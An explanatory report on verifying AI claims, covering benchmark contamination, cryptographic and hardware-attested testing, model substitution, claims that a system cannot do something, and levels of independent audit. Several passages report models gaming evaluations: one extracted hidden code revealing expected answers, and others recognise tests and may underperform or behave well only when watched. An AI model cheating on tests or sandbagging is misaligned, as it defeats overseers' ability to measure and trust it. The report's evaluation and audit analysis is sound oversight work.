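Developers' reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined on bias and environmental impact. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously. But only developers could give authoritative information about where the training data came from, what the model cost, what computers it ran on and how data workers were treated. In the interviews, developers said such disclosures got low priority unless they helped sell the product or a law required them.

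The study covers social impacts, and developers report general capability scores much more readily. It also leaves out joint tests by developers and bodies such as METR, because those concern other risks. Still, the division probably applies to capability claims too. An outsider with access to the letter tool can test how often its drafts are right and whether it does worse on letters in poor English, but can't find out by using it whose letters the vendor trained it on.

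### Independent testers and their funding

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, and Artificial Analysis, a company, publish scores for models they didn't build. They usually buy access as any customer would, run each model on the same benchmarks with a standard set-up, and describe their method. The developer therefore doesn't decide how many attempts to allow or whether to publish a bad result. But a standard set-up may suit some models better than others, as CORE-Agent suited Claude Opus 4.6 better than GPT-5.4. If an independent score is lower than the developer's, the developer may have exaggerated, or the tester may not have got the best out of the model.

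The AI industry often funds this work. Epoch AI relies mainly on philanthropic grants but also takes commissions, some from AI companies. Artificial Analysis publishes its rankings for free and sells subscriptions and private testing. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena's revenue had reached a rate of $100 million a year, eight months after it began selling detailed performance data to AI laboratories and other companies. Some of the firms Arena ranks are therefore likely to be its customers. That isn't evidence of favouritism, and a tester caught selling good scores would lose the reputation its business depends on. But the payments are relevant to judging how independent a tester is.

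Epoch AI didn't disclose that OpenAI had paid for its FrontierMath benchmark until OpenAI announced a result on it. The benchmark consists of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch kept nearly all of them secret so that developers couldn't train on the answers. On December 20, 2024, a few weeks after the benchmark's release, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with no more than 2% for earlier models. Epoch's agreement with OpenAI had kept it from disclosing the funding earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it.

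OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. According to Epoch, the company had promised verbally not to train on them, and Epoch was preparing 50 more problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise. But keeping the problems secret, which was supposed to make the score trustworthy, also meant that outsiders had to take the word of two organisations with a financial tie.

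In April 2025, Epoch independently tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had put on sale, and it scored about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI's own score might have been higher because OpenAI used a better scaffold, more computing power or a different selection of problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another benchmark and had tested o3 in December, said that the version on sale was a different model from the one it had tested. Both scores could therefore be accurate, but only Epoch's applied to the model customers could buy.

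### Public questions leak, and secret ones require trust

Published questions can end up in a model's training data, as those in SWE-bench Verified did. If a tester keeps the questions secret, they are less likely to leak, but readers can't see whether they are fair. The International Network suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination. Canada's AI safety institute has argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for material that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system, and for questions that would leak into training data, as AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it. (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute.)

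Even secret questions don't stay entirely secret when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because the tester has to send the questions there. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping them, but the tester can't see whether the developer complies.

Four partial remedies exist. Two of them are ordinary practice, and the others are mostly still experimental for large models.

**Held-out questions.** A third party writes a set of questions, publishes some so that readers can judge what kind of test it is, and keeps the rest hidden. It then runs each model on both parts and compares the scores. Suppose the two parts are equally difficult, with 100 questions each, and a model scores 90% on the public part and 70% on the hidden one. If the model's true accuracy were 80% on both, chance would produce a gap of more than about 11 points only one time in 20. A 20-point gap is therefore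 a strong sign that the model has seen the public answers.

A good score on the hidden part is evidence that the model can answer new questions of that kind, provided the third party chose the hidden questions fairly and kept them secret. The main drawback is having to write new questions as old ones stop being useful, which is expensive when each needs a specialist. The benefits office already has last year's letters, so its sealed batch is a held-out set that takes only a clerk's time to prepare.

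**Publishing a hash first.** A hash is a short string of letters and digits that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A tester can use this to promise something without revealing it:

1. The tester writes a file with the questions, the answer key and the pass mark, and adds a long random number.
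2. The tester calculates the file's hash and publishes it somewhere dated that nobody can quietly edit.
3. The tester runs the test and announces the score.
4. Later, when secrecy no longer matters, the tester releases the file. Anyone can calculate its hash and compare it with the published one.

A matching hash proves that the tester didn't change the questions or the pass mark after seeing the answers. A tester can use the same method to commit to a result before showing it to the vendor. The random number matters when the file's contents are easy to guess. If the file said only "57 out of 60", the vendor could calculate the hashes of all 61 possible results and see which one matched.

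Hashing takes seconds and the software is free. But a hash doesn't show that the contents are true, and a dishonest tester could publish hashes of ten different results and later reveal only the flattering one. A numbered public register, with each test entered before it begins, would make it much harder to hide the other nine. It would also have made it much harder to hide results from Meta's 27 versions.

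**Tests inside attested hardware.** Some processors have a sealed area that even the owner of the computer isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what is running in that area. A developer that won't hand over its model and a tester that won't hand over its questions could use such a chip like this:

1. Both agree on a test program and read its code.
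2. The developer sends in the model and the tester sends in the questions, each in encrypted form that only the sealed area can unlock.
3. The chip calculates hashes of the program, the model and the questions, and runs the test.
4. It releases the score and the hashes, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
5. Readers check the signature against the manufacturer's public records.

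The signed statement shows that this program gave this score to this model on these questions, without either side revealing its secrets to the other. On recent Nvidia chips, the sealed mode slows a large language model by only a few per cent, so most of the burden is the engineering work. But readers have to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted signing keys from recent Intel and AMD systems using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so the test shouldn't run in the developer's building.

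A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret parts. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its model, such as a hash, then runs the model on the test questions and produces a mathematical proof that the model with that fingerprint gave those answers. Checking the proof works somewhat like a random inspection. If a false calculation had a 50% chance of passing each of 40 independent checks, it would have about a one in a trillion chance of passing them all.

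The reader has to trust only the mathematics and the software, not a chip manufacturer, but producing a proof takes a great deal of computing. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported that proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that engineers adjust in training) took just under 15 minutes, while the run itself takes seconds. Proving 60 letter drafts at that speed would take about 15 hours, and many commercial models are much larger. The proof is under 200 kilobytes and quick to check.

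A zero-knowledge proof and an attestation each show that a certain model earned a certain score. They don't show that the questions were fair, that the model hadn't seen them in training, or that the developer didn't test many models and report only the best score. A buyer should still ask about these things when a score is described as "cryptographically verified."

### Whether customers get the tested model

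None of these checks helps if the vendor releases a different model from the one tested. The version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that reached second place on Arena in April 2025 was not the one people could download. Arena's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). When the downloadable version entered the ranking, it came 32nd. Under its 2026 rules, Arena requires a company that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and removes the model if they differ.

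Substitution needn't be deliberate. Several companies may run the same open-weight model, and some compress it to save money, limit how much text it can read or set it up wrongly. The International Network warns that the same model can perform materially differently from one provider to another. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the original files. For 11 services, the answers differed by more than chance would explain. Those customers were not getting exactly the model that Meta had published scores for, though the answers they got weren't necessarily worse.

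The simplest way for a customer to check which model they are using is to ask the vendor for the dated version number and have it written into the contract. This relies on the vendor's honesty. So does asking the model what it is, since the vendor can tell it what to answer, and models also often get their own names wrong. With an open-weight model, a technically able customer can download the original file, confirm its hash and run it directly. The International Network advises testers to try a few questions first and investigate if the results are far from published scores.

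A customer can also use Gao and colleagues' method to check whether a model has changed over time. On the first day, the customer sends a few dozen requests several times each and saves the answers. Each month, the customer sends the requests again and uses a statistical test to see whether the new answers differ from the saved ones. One changed answer proves nothing, because the same model can answer the same request differently, but a consistent shift in wording or length suggests a new model or new settings. The test costs very little because nobody has to mark the answers.

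The benefits office has to mark some drafts itself to find out whether a change has made them worse. Suppose it draws a fresh random 60 letters every quarter and complains if supervisors accept 52 or fewer of the drafts. If the tool is still right 95% of the time, this check would set off a false alarm about once in 100 quarters. The check would catch a drop to 80% in 93% of quarters, but it would catch a drop to 90% in only 25% of them, so a small decline could easily go unnoticed for a year.

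A vendor that knows who is testing could also give the tester a better model than it gives everyone else. Artificial Analysis says it guards against this by opening some accounts under other names. The benefits office can do much the same by sending its test letters through a caseworker's usual account on a normal working day.

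## Claims that a system cannot do something

The letter tool's vendor might make an absence claim by promising the benefits office that the tool cannot wrongly tell a resident that a benefit has ended. Laboratories make more serious absence claims, such as when they assure regulators that a new model can't break into a company's computers. Critics also make them when they tell newspaper readers that AI can't do some job at all.

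A single counterexample refutes a claim that a system cannot do something, such as one wrong letter from a tool said to be incapable of writing one. A thousand correct letters would not prove the claim. When a test finds no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate, but only for similar letters and an unchanged set-up. The limit accounts for chance, but not for a tester who didn't know how to get the best (or the worst) out of the system.

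### From "it failed" to "it can't"

Suppose a laboratory's staff ask a model 50 times to break into a test network, and it fails every time. They conclude that it can't break into networks. This follows only if four premises are true:

1. The staff tried hard. They gave the model clear instructions, suitable tools and enough time and computing power. Evaluators call this effort elicitation.
2. The test network was representative. A model that fails on one network may succeed on another with different weaknesses.
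3. The model performed at its best. It didn't refuse, give up early or hold back.
4. Later tools won't help. Programmers often write better scaffolds for a model after its release, and the same model can then do more.

A success doesn't depend on any of these. A model that gets in after a clumsy request has still got in.

The success must be genuine, though. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks before its release, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR summarizes such tests by estimating the task length, in human working time, at which the model fails half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

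### How two settings tripled a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in early 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. A reader could easily have concluded that language models can't learn an unfamiliar game.

OpenAI's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol also did badly, since it had completed much longer commercial games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the benchmark's standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. The staff turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its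 own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher figure, but the benchmark's owner, ARC Prize, later measured a similar effect in a newer model (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 98.6% with one that used OpenAI's features. At low effort, it scored 17.5% with the standard scaffold and 98.0% with the other. The low-effort test with the standard scaffold also cost more, at about $38,000 compared with $21,000, so spending more on a test does not guarantee a higher score.

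ARC Prize keeps the standard scaffold so that every company's model plays under the same conditions. That makes sense for comparing models, but the higher score matters more for a claim that a model cannot do something, because it shows what the model can do when set up well. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepts that companies may use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported," according to The Decoder.

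### Safety margins and careful wording

Nobody can try every scaffold, so evaluators assume that a model can do somewhat more than it did in their tests. They also try to test it under better conditions than most users will have. OpenAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to using the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Even then, the framework treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

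A laboratory can also leave a margin by acting before the measured score reaches the dangerous level. If it thinks a model would be dangerous at 60% on some test, and better scaffolds have tended to double scores, it should add safeguards once the model reaches 30%. The size of this margin is a guess based on past models. For example, better settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. A tester who expected the same of GPT-6 Astra would have estimated that its score could rise from 17.5% to about 53%, but it could reach 98%.

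*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a company should publish its result as a lower bound and disclose how it elicited that result, so that others know what it didn't test. Testers can also show these limits by writing "the model did not solve the task" instead of "the model cannot solve the task", which predicts that everyone else's attempts will fail too. In *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular limits its conclusions about the model to "the tested configuration".

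METR said it did "not believe" that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research. It didn't consider any of its own time estimates robust, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. The conclusion may well be right, but readers can see from METR's explanation that it is a judgement based partly on the developer's own figures.

In August 2026, OpenAI made a weaker claim, saying that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when told only the goal. "Cannot rule out" means that the tests no longer support the claim that the model lacks the ability, and that the company should take precautions. It doesn't mean that the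 model has the ability.

### The Zero Energy test

Four months later, the UK's AI Security Institute published evidence on that question. It had built Zero Energy, a simulation of the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the institute's earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for models to find, and security experts reviewed its design. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

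In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of about $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. The testers switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it. The testers also made a set-up mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The models had no passwords, but they effectively started as intruders who already had a foothold.

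These conditions affect the two results differently. The last column assumes that GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start as the Astra models, as Thesis9's account suggests.

| Condition | What it means for the Astra successes | What it means for the GPT-5.6 Sol failures |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | They don't show what the public versions would agree to do. | Refusals are unlikely to explain them. |
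| Head start from the set-up error | They don't show that the models can break in from outside. | The model failed even with this help. |
| No security team | They don't show that the models could avoid being caught. | The model failed even with nobody trying to stop it. |
| Limited time, computing and instructions | The models succeeded within the limits. | More of any of these might have led to success. |
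| One small network without cloud systems or real users | Other networks may be harder. | Other networks may be easier. |

The results therefore show that both Astra models, with safeguards off and a foothold inside, can take over this hardened network without human help. They also show that the models do so reliably, within limits, since a model with an 80% success rate would still succeed in 12 out of 12 runs about 7% of the time, and all the runs were on the same network. The results don't support the headline that anyone with a subscription can now hack a real company. The Institute plans to test the two starting points separately, which should show whether the models also succeed from outside.

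GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show only that it did not take over Zero Energy with the time, computing and instructions it was given. The Institute noted that more time or computing, or different prompting, might have changed the result. The failures also do not show that the model is harmless. Irregular found that, without the usual cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit serious, previously unknown flaws in several real systems.

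The test also shows how quickly a claim that a system cannot do something can go out of date. The Institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and models solved it on its first use. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that nobody had expected this until the following year, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If the Institute had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, the claim that AI cannot break into a well-secured network might have seemed reasonable.

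### Models that recognise a test

The third premise, that the model performed at its best, has become harder to defend because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. METR reported "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Forkast, the evaluation group Apollo Research tested the same model for deliberate underperformance. The model tried to work out the test's purpose and adapt to it, but in about 70% of the samples it was completely wrong about what the testers were measuring.

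If a model can recognize that it is being tested, its failures are weaker evidence that it lacks an ability, because it may fail deliberately. Its genuine successes are still good evidence that it has the ability. Similarly, a doctor learns little when a conscript who hopes to avoid the army says he can't read the bottom line of an eye chart, but knows he can see it if he reads it correctly. This doesn't mean that any particular failure was deliberate. The Institute suggested more ordinary explanations in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol, such as too little time or the wrong prompting.

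The problem is worse for claims about how a model behaves, such as "this model does not deceive its users", since a model that recognises a test might behave well only while it is being tested. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice anything worse. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. Telling whether a model is behaving well or hiding its misbehaviour takes deeper access to the developer's systems than testers usually get before a release.

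### The same standard for sceptics

The claim that AI can't do something is also an absence claim and needs the same four premises. Published research often fails to establish them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Only 18.4% of the full papers gave the date of the test. Of the full papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on.

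The typical paper also used a model well behind the best one available at the time. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the median gap was about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This figure depends partly on estimated test dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the gap was only about a third as large. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the tests, so they don't know how many of the conclusions would change with a better model. A study of an old model can be accurate about that model, but a newspaper misleads readers if it shortens "this model, with no tools and reasoning switched off, missed the diagnosis" to "AI can't diagnose patients".

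The wording of such claims matters. In mid-2026 ARC Prize wrote that solving the ARC-AGI-3 games "remains hard for today's AI". Because "today's" limited the claim to AI at the time, it did not become false when GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score. The statement "GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% with the standard scaffold" is also still true, but a claim that language models can't learn unfamiliar games would have been wrong within months.

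Sceptics have a much easier task when a vendor says that its product never makes a certain mistake. They need only one example of the mistake, however hard it was to find, provided that a real user could encounter it.

### What a well-supported absence claim looks like

Some claims that a system cannot do something don't depend on the model's abilities. If the letter tool has no connection to the city's payment system, it can't stop anyone's payments, however capable its model is. The office should ask for limits like this wherever it can, because an engineer can check a connection more easily than a caseworker can check every possible letter. Someone still has to do that check, because even the Institute's specialists gave the models in Zero Energy more access than they meant to.

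No such barrier can stop the tool from writing a wrong sentence, so the office has to rely on tests for that. A vendor with good evidence might say that in November 2026, version 4.1 of the tool, using the city's instructions and no web access, drafted replies to 3,000 randomly chosen letters, and none wrongly told a resident that a benefit had ended. Two benefits specialists then spent two weeks writing 400 difficult letters to provoke that mistake, but the tool never made it. The vendor would add that the finding expires after six months, or as soon as anyone changes the model, the instructions or the tools, so the office knows when to ask for new tests.

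## What an independent audit examines

Suppose the letter tool's vendor reports that the tool drafted replies to 3,000 letters and never wrongly told a resident that a benefit had ended. The benefits office can't tell from the report whether the vendor left out an earlier test that went badly. To find out, someone would have to check the vendor's records, which few vendors will open to every customer. An auditor can examine them in confidence and publish a conclusion that all customers can use.

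### Audits and the things that resemble them

Four features distinguish an audit: stated criteria, independence, access to non-public information, and a conclusion that others can rely on. Vendors sometimes offer other documents as if they were audits:

| | Stated criteria | Independence | Non-public access | Conclusion for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation | A scoring rule | Only if a third party runs it | Often none | Yes, if the tester publishes it |
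| Management-system certificate | Yes, for the company's procedures | Yes, if an outside body issues it | Yes, to the company's records | Yes, but only about the procedures |
| Consultancy review | Whatever the client asks for | Limited, because the client sets the questions | Usually | No, the report is for the client |

Auditors check whether the company's statements about itself are true. They may also run evaluations, as anyone with an account can. A consultant may see as much as an auditor does, but the client owns the consultant's report, so a vendor can quote the most favorable sentence and withhold the rest. The office should ask who commissioned the report, who it is addressed to and whether customers may read the full conclusion.

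AI audits often lack stated criteria. An auditor can check the claim that 95% of drafts matched a written answer key, but not the claim that a tool is "responsible". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this problem is serious for the most advanced models. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Her essay concerns the risk of humans losing control of AI, for which no settled measurements exist. A tool that drafts letters is much easier to audit, because the auditor can use the office's own answer key as the criterion.

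### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate confirms

A vendor may answer a question about accuracy with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to manage its work on AI. It requires a company to assess risks, assign responsibility for them, keep records and correct problems. A certification body visits the company, checks that it does these things and issues a certificate for a named part of the business.

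The standard requires a proper procedure for recording complaints but sets no minimum accuracy. Two vendors could both hold the certificate even if supervisors would accept 95% of one tool's drafts and 70% of the other's.

The certificate is still evidence for a process claim. Orderly procedures are useful because a company that keeps no test records can't notice that its tool has got worse. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, group the standard with guidance that organisations mainly use internally to govern their AI. If a vendor shows the benefits office a certificate, the office should check that it covers the team that makes the letter tool, and should still ask for the accuracy results.

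### What the records can reveal

Auditors are most useful for process claims. An auditor with IntelliVision's files, for example, could have counted the faces in its training data.

To check whether the vendor ran its tests as described, an auditor can pick some results from the vendor's report, find the logs for them and rerun the tests. This often reveals mistakes. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says that repeating a test can expose errors in the original code, biased scoring, or a model that answers differently after a tiny change in wording.

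To find test results that the vendor left out, an auditor has to start from a source other than the report. The auditor can take records the vendor had no reason to edit, such as its computing bills, and check that each test run they show also appears in the report. Suppose the bills show 200 test runs and the vendor left out ten. An auditor who traces 30 runs chosen at random has about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the vendor left out only one disastrous run, the chance falls to 15%, so the auditor would need to trace nearly all 200 to be confident of finding it.

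An auditor can also check that customers get the audited model, which customers themselves can only judge by comparing answers. The auditor can compare the model file used in the tests with the file on the vendor's servers, and look up when the vendor last changed the tool's instructions.

None of these checks shows whether the vendor's test letters resembled the office's own, unless the auditor's criteria cover that too.

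### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Auditors describe their access to an AI system by how much of its inner workings they can examine. With black-box access, the auditor enters prompts and reads the responses, as a customer would, though perhaps with the filters switched off. With grey-box access, the auditor can also see some of the system's internal information, such as its hidden instructions, samples of its logs or part of the model's internal activity. With white-box access, the auditor can follow the model's calculations as it responds and train it a little further to see what else it could do.

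The difference between black-box access and access to a model's internal activity matters most if the model might recognise a test. A black-box auditor sees only that the model behaved well, but examining its internal activity gives an auditor other ways to find out whether it was holding back.

An auditor with the complete model might still not know whether the company's staff deleted a bad result, because that information is in emails, logs and people's memories. Secrecy needn't prevent auditors from getting access to these sources. Companies already let financial auditors and potential buyers see confidential papers in controlled rooms or on equipment the company monitors.

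### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report that they found no problem, even if one spent three weeks with an ordinary account and the other spent a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers could tell such audits apart. The levels are not an official standard, and several of the paper's authors work for organisations, including METR, that assess AI companies.

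| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system; some internal documents; written statements from the company | Private tests for dangerous abilities; brief attempts to defeat the safeguards; interviews with key staff | Achievable already |
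| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of computing, decisions and past incidents | Rerunning some of the company's tests; looking for deliberate underperformance; matching the audited model to the deployed one; comparing practice with written policy | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; all training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Automatic monitoring; study of the models' inner workings; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
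| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independently chosen teams; records that show any tampering | Inspection of the computer hardware; unannounced visits; rewards for whistleblowers; attempts to cheat the auditors' own methods | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed that heavy investment would start soon. The paper described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI (general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

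Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can detect errors, while those at AAL-3 and AAL-4 also aim to detect deception. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and they can catch carelessness or a company that reported only its best scores. But they assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that nobody is deceiving them, so they could miss a well-hidden training run. AAL-3 auditors should catch most concealment, though perhaps not a very sophisticated scheme that tampers with the monitoring. AAL-4 auditors assume that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. The paper compares this with the checks countries make on each other under arms control treaties.

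The paper's sample conclusions show how much the level changes what an auditor can state. At AAL-1, the auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might report having reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. The AAL-1 finding doesn't prove that the system can't give such help, especially since three weeks is little time to find the best way of using it.

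Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible, and it gave METR drafts of its argument, including the passages hidden from the public. Assessors sometimes also rely on a company's answers to questions. METR (2025) reported that it was more confident its test results weren't misleading because of OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist". Those answers are reasonable evidence if OpenAI gave them carefully and honestly, but the checklist alone isn't enough to show that it did.

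The paper's rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. A city office couldn't pay that to check a letter tool, although one audit could serve thousands of customers. The levels aren't meant for companies that only build on someone else's model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model too. This makes sense for dangers that begin with the model, such as help with building weapons. But an auditor could learn a great deal about the accuracy of benefits letters by testing the finished tool.

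### Right about the system, wrong about the company

An audit can be correct about everything it covered and still mislead readers. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

Auditors can examine the wrong system. A developer runs many systems at once, including unfinished models, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The product that behaves best is often the easiest to audit. For example, the letter tool's vendor might have an audit of its standard edition, while the benefits office uses a version that engineers modified for the city.

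Settings can also change after the auditors leave. The model may stay the same while the company rewrites its instructions, loosens a filter, connects it to a new source of documents or sends some requests to a cheaper model at busy times. An audit done in March may then not describe the system in use later. The paper proposes that conclusions should lapse automatically when their assumptions stop holding. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as management once or twice a year, look again after a major release or incident, and use software to monitor the settings. At the end of 2025, most outside assessments were one-off and covered a single point in time.

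Parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination. Suppose one auditor finds that the letter tool makes few mistakes and that caseworkers catch most of them. A second auditor finds that the city's mail system works as designed, including a feature that sends any draft nobody has opened within two days. During a busy week, residents would receive letters that no person had read. Conversely, strong controls can make a worrying model fairly safe to use.

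Finally, a company can protect its product well but leave its own files exposed. Even if customers need passwords and are constantly monitored, a thief who copies the model from a poorly guarded server can run it without safeguards. At least two frontier AI companies have had AI research stolen. Similarly, the vendor of the letter tool might encrypt every letter that passes through the product but keep copies of some in an unprotected test folder.

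For these reasons, the paper recommends that auditors assess whole companies, including their computers and management as well as their models. Until such audits are common, readers need to check which system, settings and dates an audit report covers.

### The developers' view

The Frontier Model Forum's report describes a more modest role for outsiders. It covers what the Forum's member companies call third-party assessments, not auditing more broadly. An assessor can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test the same claim with different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. That last role is closer to consultancy than to auditing, so a statement that outside experts "took part in testing" doesn't mean that anyone checked the company's claims.

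The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but not replace it. It argues that internal teams know their systems best, that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work, and that repeating tests is expensive and may expose trade secrets. Repeating a test exactly may also be impossible, because it requires a nearly identical model, complete notes on the original test and some allowance for answers that vary from run to run.

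Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, and like the developers, they see audits as an addition to internal work. They disagree with the developers about who should choose what to examine. The developers describe companies bringing in assessors where appropriate, at the times and depths they expect to be most informative. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors choose their own measures and, at AAL-3, be able to look into anything. This matters because a company that chooses the questions can avoid the ones it would answer badly.

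Reviews of a company's own reasoning can still find that reasoning inadequate. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how the company's staff used AI. METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and that the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

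### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its next, much deeper investigation of Anthropic, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's AI development. This matters because models that help build their successors could improve faster than outsiders can assess them.

METR staff worked on the audit of Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, records of computing use and the company's own forecasts. In October, Anthropic also began giving a METR team what its *An update on independent evaluators*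 (2026) calls "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had six people, with desks and company equipment.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. The duration and the company records resemble those of an AAL-2 audit, but an AAL-2 auditor would also have tested the key systems directly.

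In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate, which would mean that a year brought about 16 months or three years of progress at the earlier pace.

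Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores on its version of the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of which models to include. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the change. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

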